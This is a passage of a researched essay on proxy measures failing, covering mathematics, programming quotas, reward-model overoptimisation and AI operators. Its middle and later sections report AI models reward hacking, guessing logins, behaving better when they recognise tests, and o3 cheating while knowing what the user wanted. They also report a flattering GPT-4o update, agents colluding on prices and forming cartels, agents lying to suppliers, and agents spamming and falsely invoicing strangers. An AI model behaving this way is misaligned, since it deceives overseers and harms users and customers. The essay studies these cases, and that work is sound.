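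If this is right, solved problems were a good measure because people could reach a solution only through understanding, and they have become a worse one because machines can now produce solutions that nobody yet understands. This can happen without anyone mistaking the measure for the purpose. The medallists mostly accuse the companies of having different goals. A company that wants to show what its model can do gets what it wants from a solved problem whether or not students ever learn anything from the proof, so the complaint is largely that the wrong party benefits. The medallists come closest to accusing anyone of confusing the measure with the purpose when they warn against "forgetting" what solutions are for.

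Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the mathematical profession has mistaken the measure for the purpose. On this account, the results that machines now produce were always a residue of mathematical work, never its real product, and the economics of the field rested on confusing the two long before AI. An appointments committee that counts theorems may have made this mistake. It may also know what the count misses, but use it because there are hundreds of applications and little time to read them.

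In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, disputes what the purpose is. He agrees that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later. But he thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He counts himself among those whose temperament the declaration seems to treat as wrong. For a mathematician at the problem-solving end, a solution is the purpose rather than a proxy for it, so one cannot accuse such a person of mistaking the measure for the purpose without first settling whose purpose counts.

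In another reply, published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Google DeepMind mathematician Timothy Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, which people proved over several decades, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians could interpret a machine's proofs in the same way. That would require enough mathematicians to still want to do the work, and the medallists worry that they won't.

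### Programmers and pull requests

Software companies can measure how much code their staff produce more easily than how useful it is. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that later had to be undone did not rise. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with what reached the public. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Where activity rose by 180 percent, each release took more than twice as much activity as before.

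A gap between a measure and an outcome does not by itself show that these companies have mistaken activity for results. Code may be waiting for review, or may go into repairs and internal tools that the public never downloads. Even if every release were excellent, people have limited time to try new programs. Downloads are also only a proxy for usefulness, since a program that a few hospitals rely on may matter more than a popular game.

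Even if most of the extra code was worthless, the developers might have known it. A developer ordered to double her output can split one change into two, which is manipulation, or submit work she thinks unnecessary to keep her job. Her manager may privately agree with her but need a good figure for the board. To show substitution, researchers would have to ask these people what they thought the extra code had achieved, in a setting where their answers had no consequences for them. Alternatively, researchers could check whether they kept counting pull requests after the order had lapsed and they had seen the figures for releases.

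## Do machine-learning systems fail in the same way?

A machine may raise a number without any information about what the number is for, whereas a developer who pads her code to meet a quota knows the code's purpose. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener described this danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), using the example of a machine that learns to win a war game. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, even its survival. Wiener wrote that people who use such machines had better be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

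Wiener's warning was about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody can intervene before they finish, a condition that people who quote him often leave out. Developers can stop and retrain most AI systems today, so a wrong purpose need not be disastrous, provided they notice it.

### How training works and where proxies enter

A language model produces text by means of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well across a huge collection of writing. Most then use reinforcement learning, which repeats the same cycle many thousands of times:

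1. The model makes several attempts at a task. They differ because it picks its words partly at random.
2. A grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

In this cycle, only the score changes the weights, so training reinforces whatever earned the score, whether or not it serves the task's purpose. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly in 10 of 100 attempts, and in 2 others gets full marks through a flaw in the grader. Training makes both honest work and cheating more common. If the task is too hard for the model, every honest attempt scores zero, and training reinforces only the cheating.

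A model that sorts pictures or patients is usually scored on how well its answers match labels that someone attached to the data, so the proxy is agreement with those labels. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) describes an example that the researcher Kate Crawford found in ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that helped start the current boom in AI. A photograph of a young man drinking beer was labelled "alcoholic, boozer, soaker, souse". A model that reproduced those labels would get full marks even if the man was not an alcoholic.

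For conversation, developers ask people to compare two answers and choose the better one. People cannot do this for the millions of answers that training produces, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would choose, and use it as the grader. Its score is a proxy for people's choices, which are a proxy for the quality of the answers. For programming, the grader is often an automatic test that runs the code and checks the results.

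Even with a perfect grader, there would be a gap between the intended goal and what the model learns. Maier and colleagues point out that training never optimises its formula exactly, because the model has a limited size, the search stops before it finds the best weights, and the data cover only part of the world. They give the example of a model that learns to recognise insects from outdoor photographs and may then fail when the background is unusual, because it has partly learned to recognise foliage. A model can therefore fail to serve the proxy as well as the purpose.

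### How far can one push a reward model?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a reward model fails when answers are optimised against it. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against one of these, and measured how the gold score changed.

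In the simpler of their two methods, known as best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. As *n* grew, the small model's score went on rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and could then fall. The researchers measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's ordinary ones by a distance *d*, which is the square root of a standard statistical quantity, the KL divergence. The gold score closely followed the formula

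*d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* describes how fast answers improve at first and *β* how fast the reward model's errors catch up. The gold score peaks when *d* is *α*/2*β*.

With illustrative values of 1 for *α* and 0.2 for *β*, quality peaks when picking the best-scoring of about 1,400 answers. Searching further gives worse answers with better scores. If a better reward model halves *β*, the peak moves to about 200 billion answers, more than anyone would generate. In the experiments, larger reward models and more data made the fall gentler. The curve for reinforcement learning had a slightly different shape, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), but also rose and then fell.

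These experiments compare one model with another, so they leave out any difference between the gold standard and what people want. They also don't show how common the pattern is outside language models. To find out, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues built many small artificial worlds for *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), such as grids that a simulated agent crosses to collect points. They gave each world a random true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it more and more. In 19.3 percent of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder. This figure is not an estimate for real systems, because developers choose a proxy that seems to fit, whereas these researchers drew theirs at random. It does suggest that the fall is common but not inevitable.

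Their explanation is geometric. A walker wants to go north but has a compass that points north-east. In an open field, she follows the needle and gets further north with every step. Then she meets a wall that runs slightly south of east. Walking along it still takes her partly in the direction of the needle, so she carries on, but she is now moving slightly south. In the same way, training may improve the true reward until the agent reaches the limits of what it can do, after which the only way to raise the proxy further may be to lower the true reward.

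If the walker knows that her compass is wrong by at most 45 degrees, she can stop as soon as her path turns more than 45 degrees from the needle. In general, the safe turn is 90 degrees minus the largest possible error. Until then, every step takes her closer to her goal, wherever it lies within that range. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a stopping rule based on this idea prevents the true reward from falling. But the walker will also stop if she wanted to go east, even though the path along the wall would have taken her there. A developer who wants to use the rule needs to know the largest possible error in the reward, and usually doesn't.

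### Reward hacking in the models of 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheats less than earlier models in at least some tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in about 10 percent of runs on tasks that contained a tempting shortcut, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

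On one task, adding a sentence saying that the environment measured how AI agents behave cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate of cheating may partly reflect how well a model recognises tests.

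Anthropic's audit gives some support to this worry. As cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, Anthropic linked a choice the model made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. Anthropic said little about whether treating situations as tests made the model behave better or worse.

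In September 2026, OpenAI reported an even larger improvement in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the new model. In tests of what its models do when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests, that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A perfect result in 100 trials, for example, would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent.

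*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* doubts that the improvement is real. The two models came out less than two months apart, so OpenAI plausibly trained them in similar ways and would have had to correct serious reward hacking very quickly. This argument is a reason to run more tests, but it relies on a guess about how OpenAI trained the model.

Training records show what a model's developers have actually rewarded, not just what the model might do when a test tempts it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a search for episodes in which the model looked for answers or hidden tests outside the task's own materials. Across a large set of programming environments, about 0.06 percent of episodes contained a cheat that earned a reward, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common. In the environments shared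 with recent models, every model tried to cheat in roughly 20 to 28 percent of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Another Claude model flagged the episodes, so the figures exclude any cheats it missed.

Even 0.06 percent can matter, because training involves so many episodes. In ten million, it would be 6,000 rewarded cheats.

Anthropic found a more serious fault in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. A few of these tasks began at a login page but supplied no password. The model could earn its reward only by getting past the page, so training rewarded guessing. The company then built a new test from environments without this fault. Every Claude model it tested tried to obtain login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more extreme in about 20 percent of runs. The company also audited all its computer-use environments and found that about half either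 rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat.

It had checked those environments before using them, but with older models that could not find some of the cheats. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, compares this with computer security, where a program that is safe against today's attackers may not be safe against next year's. Developers therefore have to repeat the check with each new model.

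Results on impossible tasks are easier to interpret because any apparent success must be cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an earlier system card, gives figures from April 2026 for two Claude models.

| Model | Impossible task | Cheated | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | Programming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |
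| Mythos Preview | Using a computer screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less on both kinds of task and responded better to the instruction. On computer-use tasks, the instruction seems to have either made no difference to Opus 4.6 or made it cheat more. These percentages don't measure how often a model cheats in ordinary work, where most tasks are possible and few are designed to tempt it.

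### What a model learns from cheating

Cheating in a programming exercise does little harm by itself, but a model that learns to cheat may also start to misbehave in other settings. A team at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported evidence of this in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) took a model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it on real programming environments from Anthropic. As they expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing programming exercises. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to share its developers' values.

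A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat also tend to do other bad things, so training that made it more likely to cheat also made it more likely to behave badly in other ways. If so, a bad proxy can do damage well beyond the activity it was supposed to measure.

This does not always happen. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes a write-up of another training run, in which researchers used some of the same tests and found no misaligned behaviour. However, successful reward hacking was very rare in that run, so it is weak evidence of what happens when training rewards a lot of cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues also deliberately taught their model how to cheat, which a developer would normally try to prevent.

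Models may cheat even when they can describe what the user wants. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of runs on one set of research tasks and 0.7 percent on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference might arise because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. When the testers asked o3, after it had cheated, whether its conduct fitted the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times.

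In a person, o3's behaviour would look like knowing manipulation, as when a clerk alters an ambulance's recorded response time. A model's later answer is weak evidence about what happened inside it earlier, but it shows that o3 had enough information about the purpose to distinguish it from the proxy.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI later said that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained the failure in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

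OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down often means that an answer was bad, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. The company thought that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the good results, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether users liked the model, and they did. OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its scores were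 good.

### A health score that nobody gamed

In both cases, training had raised the score in a way the developers did not intend. A proxy can also fail when the software does exactly what its makers asked. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) describes the best-known example.

American hospitals and insurers used commercial software to choose patients for programmes offering extra help to people with complex needs. The software was supposed to find the patients who most needed care, but its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. Sick people usually cost more, and the software predicted cost well for both black and white patients. However, black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had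 less access to care. The software therefore scored them as healthier than they were.

At the score that automatically qualified someone for the programme, black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and his co-authors calculated that removing this disparity would raise the black share of qualifying patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Using cost as the label left out care that people needed and did not get, so more accurate predictions of cost would not have helped. No patient or doctor had manipulated anything. Cost was the wrong measure only because the programme was meant to serve patients' health; it would have been a good label for an insurer that only wanted to find expensive customers.

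The researchers reported the problem to the company that made the software, which confirmed it in data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a new label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. Under the old label, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, within days after the paper was published. In 2024 the US government adopted a rule that, from May 2025, requires health providers who receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

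### How machines differ from institutions

Machine-learning systems and public services often fail because a measure leaves something out. Predicted cost left out untreated illness, just as the town's average response time left out urgency. Both can also select for errors in the measure. A best-of-*n* search can pick answers that the reward model overrates, and an employer who hires only the top scorers can pick people whom a clerk has overmarked. In both, pressure to score well makes these failures worse, whether it comes from star ratings or from longer training.

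People who respond to a target usually know what it is for. Hanoi's rat breeders understood that the French wanted fewer rats. The health software had patients' diagnoses and medicines from insurance records, but its makers had trained it only to predict cost, and it had no information about the programme's purpose. o3's answers to METR's questions suggest that a language model can describe a purpose correctly and still act against it. Telling such a model more about the purpose may therefore help little unless training also rewards acting on it.

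An employee can also refuse to follow a bad measure. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, draws on Martin Heidegger to argue that AI systems cannot question what they optimise, because nothing matters to them. A person absorbed in a calculation may grow uneasy and ask whether she should be doing it at all. This contrast fits the health software well but current language models less well, since they can at least produce objections. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was far more likely than any other model to edit one passage in the written principles that guide its training. The passage permits unintended strategies in faulty training environments.

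Perhaps this was only text that resembles an objection. In practice, the bigger difference is that a nurse who objects can resign or talk to a journalist, and her hospital cannot directly change her values. When an ambulance crew cares about patients, a small bonus for speed changes how it spends only some of its time. Reinforcement learning changes the same weights that produce a model's other tendencies, so it can weaken whatever might have held the model back. *We need to RL less* suggests that this has already happened, and that heavy training on programming and similar skills has replaced richer values with an obsession with completing the task. This is a hypothesis, but the spread of bad behaviour in the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues gives it some support.

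Faults are much easier to find and correct in software than in human institutions. Anthropic sampled episodes at every step of training, whereas nobody systematically audited the English hospitals' waiting times. A researcher can give a model the same task hundreds of times and change one sentence, which nobody can do with a teacher. OpenAI started to withdraw its flattering ChatGPT update after three days, while Robodebt ran for four years. But a fault in a widely used model reaches all its users at once, whereas a teacher who alters answers affects one class. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time of the update.

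Tests also lose some of their value if the model can recognise them. Waiting times became a less useful measure in a similar way when English hospitals brought in extra staff for the weeks when waiting times were measured. Bevan and Hood recommended random checks for hospitals, but such checks are harder to arrange when a model can detect small signs that a situation is artificial.

### Which training remedies worked?

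Repairing the graders seems to have helped, though how much is unclear. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* infers from the low rate of rewarded cheating that Anthropic improved its environments and graders faster than the model got better at cheating. The model still tried to cheat in about a fifth of episodes. If it behaves the same way for a customer with weaker checks, more of those attempts will succeed.

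After its audit, Anthropic temporarily removed the faulty half of its computer-use environments from future training and added others that discourage cheating. It also found that an older model can uncover more of the cheats that newer models use if it has much more computing time. Fable 5.2's lower rate of cheating in November is consistent with these changes having worked, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the model's greater ability to recognise tests. Anthropic said in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

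MacDiarmid and colleagues tested remedies more directly, by applying them to models that had learned to cheat or were about to. Ordinary safety training, in which people or reward models grade conversations, made the model behave well in conversation, but it still behaved badly when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. Safety training that used a wider variety of situations worked better, and so did preventing the model from cheating.

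The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called "inoculation prompting". The model still cheated almost all the time in training, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The idea is that if the instructions permit a cheat, training on it no longer teaches the model to disobey, just as bluffing at poker does not turn a player into a liar, because the rules allow it.

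This stops a bad proxy from giving a model bad character, which is valuable when developers cannot find every flaw in a grader, but it does not improve the proxy. A customer who wants working code does not get it from a model that cheats, even if the model's character is otherwise good, so developers still have to stop the cheating by other means.

### Is maximising itself the mistake?

Wiener advised making sure the purpose is right, and the health software is good evidence that this can be enough. The software failed because it predicted cost, not because it optimised too hard. Even a crude prediction of cost would have favoured white patients, and a better label removed most of the disparity while the software still minimised its errors. The problem with Anthropic's login pages was also a specific fault that people could find and fix.

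But fixing faults one at a time may never eliminate them all. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and others that, trivial cases aside, no proxy can be guaranteed to be unhackable. The proof covers every possible way of behaving, and a weak system will explore only a few of them. A more capable system explores more, which fits Anthropic's experience with checks that older models had passed.

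Several recent papers conclude that developers should stop looking for the perfect objective. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, draw on years of work with governments and recommend what Herbert Simon called satisficing, or looking for an option that is good enough. A model that predicts which families need help changes who gets help, and so changes the data used to train the next model. As a result, the best model this year may not be the best next year. They would therefore ask only whether a model does better than what the organisation does now. In one example, a system meant to reduce the number of people held in jail before trial succeeded because it led to fewer and more equitable detentions than the court service's existing rule.

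This is sensible advice for a public office, partly because the office has to admit how it currently makes decisions. However, it still needs a way to measure which method is better. A hospital that compared the cost-based software with its old method might have found that the software predicted cost better and kept it, along with its disparity. De Unánue and Sobrino answer that people should judge a model by its effects in the world, but this would have exposed the problem only if someone had thought to compare black and white patients.

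Schmer-Galunder goes further, doubting that even precisely defined values are suitable targets for optimisation. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz watched men in Bali bet large sums at even odds on cockfights in which one bird was plainly weaker. A system that inferred their values from their bets would classify them as bad gamblers or as people who liked losing money. According to Geertz, they were showing loyalty to their allies and protecting their standing.

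Her example is a strong warning against learning values from behaviour alone, but it is less useful to someone who has to make a choice. A hospital with a hundred places on a programme must rank its patients somehow, and if it refuses to write down a rule, its staff will apply an unwritten one that nobody can audit.

In *Subjective functions* (2025), the psychologist Samuel Gershman suggests that the search for a single objective may be misguided, because people keep inventing new goals. He describes an artificial agent that chooses its own goals according to how much better than expected it can do at them. Once it has mastered a goal, the goal loses its attraction, so the agent moves on instead of maximising one number forever. But it still maximises expected surprise, and Gershman has to consider how to stop it from fooling itself by finding everything rewarding. Letting an agent pick its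 own goals also gives people less control over whether those goals are good for them.

How much a better objective helps seems to depend on the task. When a system has a narrow job and people can name what the label omits, as they could with untreated illness, changing the label may solve most of the problem. That is not enough for a general-purpose model that will use any route to a high score. The curves that Gao and his colleagues measured give a reason to stop optimising before the score reaches its maximum.

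Stopping early limits the damage from a wrong measure, but it does not settle who should choose the measure. De Unánue and Sobrino think the people with a stake in the result should choose it, not technicians. In American health care those people include insurers as well as patients, and a score good enough for an insurer may still leave sick people without help.

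## Is an AI system that serves its operator well also good for society?

The operator of an AI system is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task. The wrong-beneficiary failure occurs when the operator gets what it wants in a way that harms other people. This may happen with an insurer that only wants to predict costs, a shop whose AI sells more goods, or a platform whose AI keeps people scrolling.

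### Why a better measure of the operator's goal does not help

Suppose an online shop's AI system can write honest or exaggerated sales pitches. Honest pitches earn the shop £5,000 a week. Exaggerated ones earn £5,600 but leave buyers £1,500 worse off, because the goods are not what they expected. If the shop's takings vary by £1,000 a week for other reasons, it may never notice the difference and may carry on with honest pitches. With more exact figures, the shop would see that exaggeration earns more, so measuring the operator's goal better would make buyers worse off.

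Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, show where the missing people would enter the formula. If *f*(*x*) is the operator's cost from an action *x*, and *E*⁻ and *E*⁺ are the harms and benefits to outsiders, the system should minimise

*f*(*x*) + *γE*⁻(*x*) − *δE*⁺(*x*)

where *γ* and *δ* set how much outsiders count. An operator who cares only about its own costs sets both to zero. In the shop, exaggeration stops paying once *γ* is above 0.4, because 0.4 × £1,500 is the £600 that the shop gains. The shop's accounts cannot supply *γ*. Either the shop chooses to count its buyers' losses or somebody makes it do so.

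### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. The title refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that forces everyone to sacrifice something they value.

The researchers gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, three jobs: selling electronics listed on Amazon, campaigning for political candidates, and writing social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Another language model played twenty people, each with a different life story, who commented on the messages and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a version called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.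 The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

Each trained model then competed with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of wins minus 50 percent, in percentage points.

| Job | Model | Gain | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
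|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The clearest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with false claims rose from about 17 to 49. One post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave 80 deaths when the news story had reported at least 78. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate with training. The change in Llama's sales pitches is too small to rely on. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and two of the checks gave the same figure for the trained model as for the untrained one.

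The paper's abstract makes the trade-off in sales look steeper than it was by pairing a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training methods, and the one that increased sales by 6.3 percent increased deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but false claims in election messages did not.

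They also asked people to compare 925 pairs of Llama's sales pitches. People chose the trained model's version 56.2 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate predicted in the simulation. The trained model was therefore more persuasive to people too, but this does not show that false claims were the reason, or what happens after the sale. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A buyer who finds that it isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, whereas someone who reads a wrong death toll will probably never find out.

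### Pricing agents that avoid a price war

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) studied a different danger, that AI agents may compete too little. In their simulated market, two firms each delegated pricing to a separate GPT-4 agent told to maximise long-run profit. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Nobody suggested that they cooperate or told them that the rival was a machine.

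Each item cost 1 to supply. Firms that competed over a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The agents quickly settled on prices above 1.47. When the instructions stressed profit a second time, the firms' profits came close to a monopolist's. When the instructions instead mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more, the average price was 1.69. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79, about 22 percent above the competitive price.

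The study's demand formula shows how a high price can last without any agreement. If both firms charge 1.92, each earns about 34 a round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.65 earns about 41, while its rival earns about 20. But if the rival responds and both prices fall to 1.47, each firm earns 22. The first firm gains 7 for one round and then loses about 11 in every later round, so it does better not to cut its price if it expects retaliation.

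The agents' notes contained this kind of reasoning. To test whether it affected their prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by about 0.04, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

Both firms got what they had asked for, but their customers paid higher prices. A merchant might not know that the system was colluding. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, and its answer was no.

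When one firm's instructions stressed profit and the other's mentioned undercutting, the second firm earned more, which gives firms a reason to prefer the more competitive agent. But both firms still charged more than 1.47. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing how much of several products to supply divided the market between them, so the problem is not limited to agents that set prices.

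### Vending machines and cartels

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, gives each model a simulated vending machine, $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can contact one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how recent models behaved.

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct |
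|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Considered and rejected collusion about 30 times; lied to suppliers |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, a supplier matched one of the model's invented quotes.

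The model that earned the most never lied, so dishonesty was not necessary for profit in this simulation. But the instruction to make money did not prevent dishonesty, and knowing the law did not always help. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors anyway. It also broke 11 truces, which probably limited the harm to customers, since a cartel cannot keep prices high for long if its members keep cheating.

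Fable 5 did much the same. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied failing AI-run businesses. Many businesses in their simulations went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses led agents to switch tools, often to harmful ones.

### From simulations to real markets

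A model that recognises a simulation may behave better or worse in a real business. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* notes that a model can excuse bad behaviour on the grounds that no real person is affected. But Opus 4.8 also declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules", apparently to avoid being penalised in the simulation.

In two tests, agents used real money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven models that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and invoiced strangers for $12,431. Qwen 3.8 billed nearly all of that amount, for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them unwanted messages. The testers cancelled the invoices, and the agents earned nothing.

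Andon Labs began a stricter test on 30 November 2026. Its rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money, and the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and losses of about $2,700.

These tests show that agents will make real strangers worse off, but not that operators profit from it. The operators lost money too, so the tests are only partly cases of the wrong beneficiary. Three days is also very little time to build a business, and the results are weak evidence about agents that work for an established company with customers and a brand.

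Pricing provides better evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Stations that adopted it raised their profit margins, but only if they had local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only when all of them had adopted the software. Greater efficiency alone would not easily explain this, since stations without competitors should have gained too.

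That software was older and simpler than a language model. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have since begun to use generative AI for pricing. They also cite research showing that firms which adopted AI pricing increased their mark-ups faster than others, though successful firms may be quicker to adopt it. Their experimental market had two firms, no newcomers and no customers who could haggle. The experiment therefore shows how prices can stay high without an agreement, but not how much more people pay in real shops.

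### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking system in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). The system ranked posts largely by how likely each user was to click, reply or share. In February 2023 they collected the posts at the top of 806 users' feeds, along with the latest posts from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users to rate both.

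Of the political posts that Twitter's ranking selected, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38 percent. Users said that the posts selected by the ranking made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the ranking's selection overall, but not its political posts.

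Engagement was therefore a poor measure of what people wanted to read about politics, but probably a much better measure of what Twitter wanted, since the company sold advertising and earned more when people stayed longer. The audit found both failures in one system. A platform that only got better at measuring what its users wanted to read would still have no reason to consider people who don't use the site but are attacked in angry posts.

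### Whose interests should a system serve?

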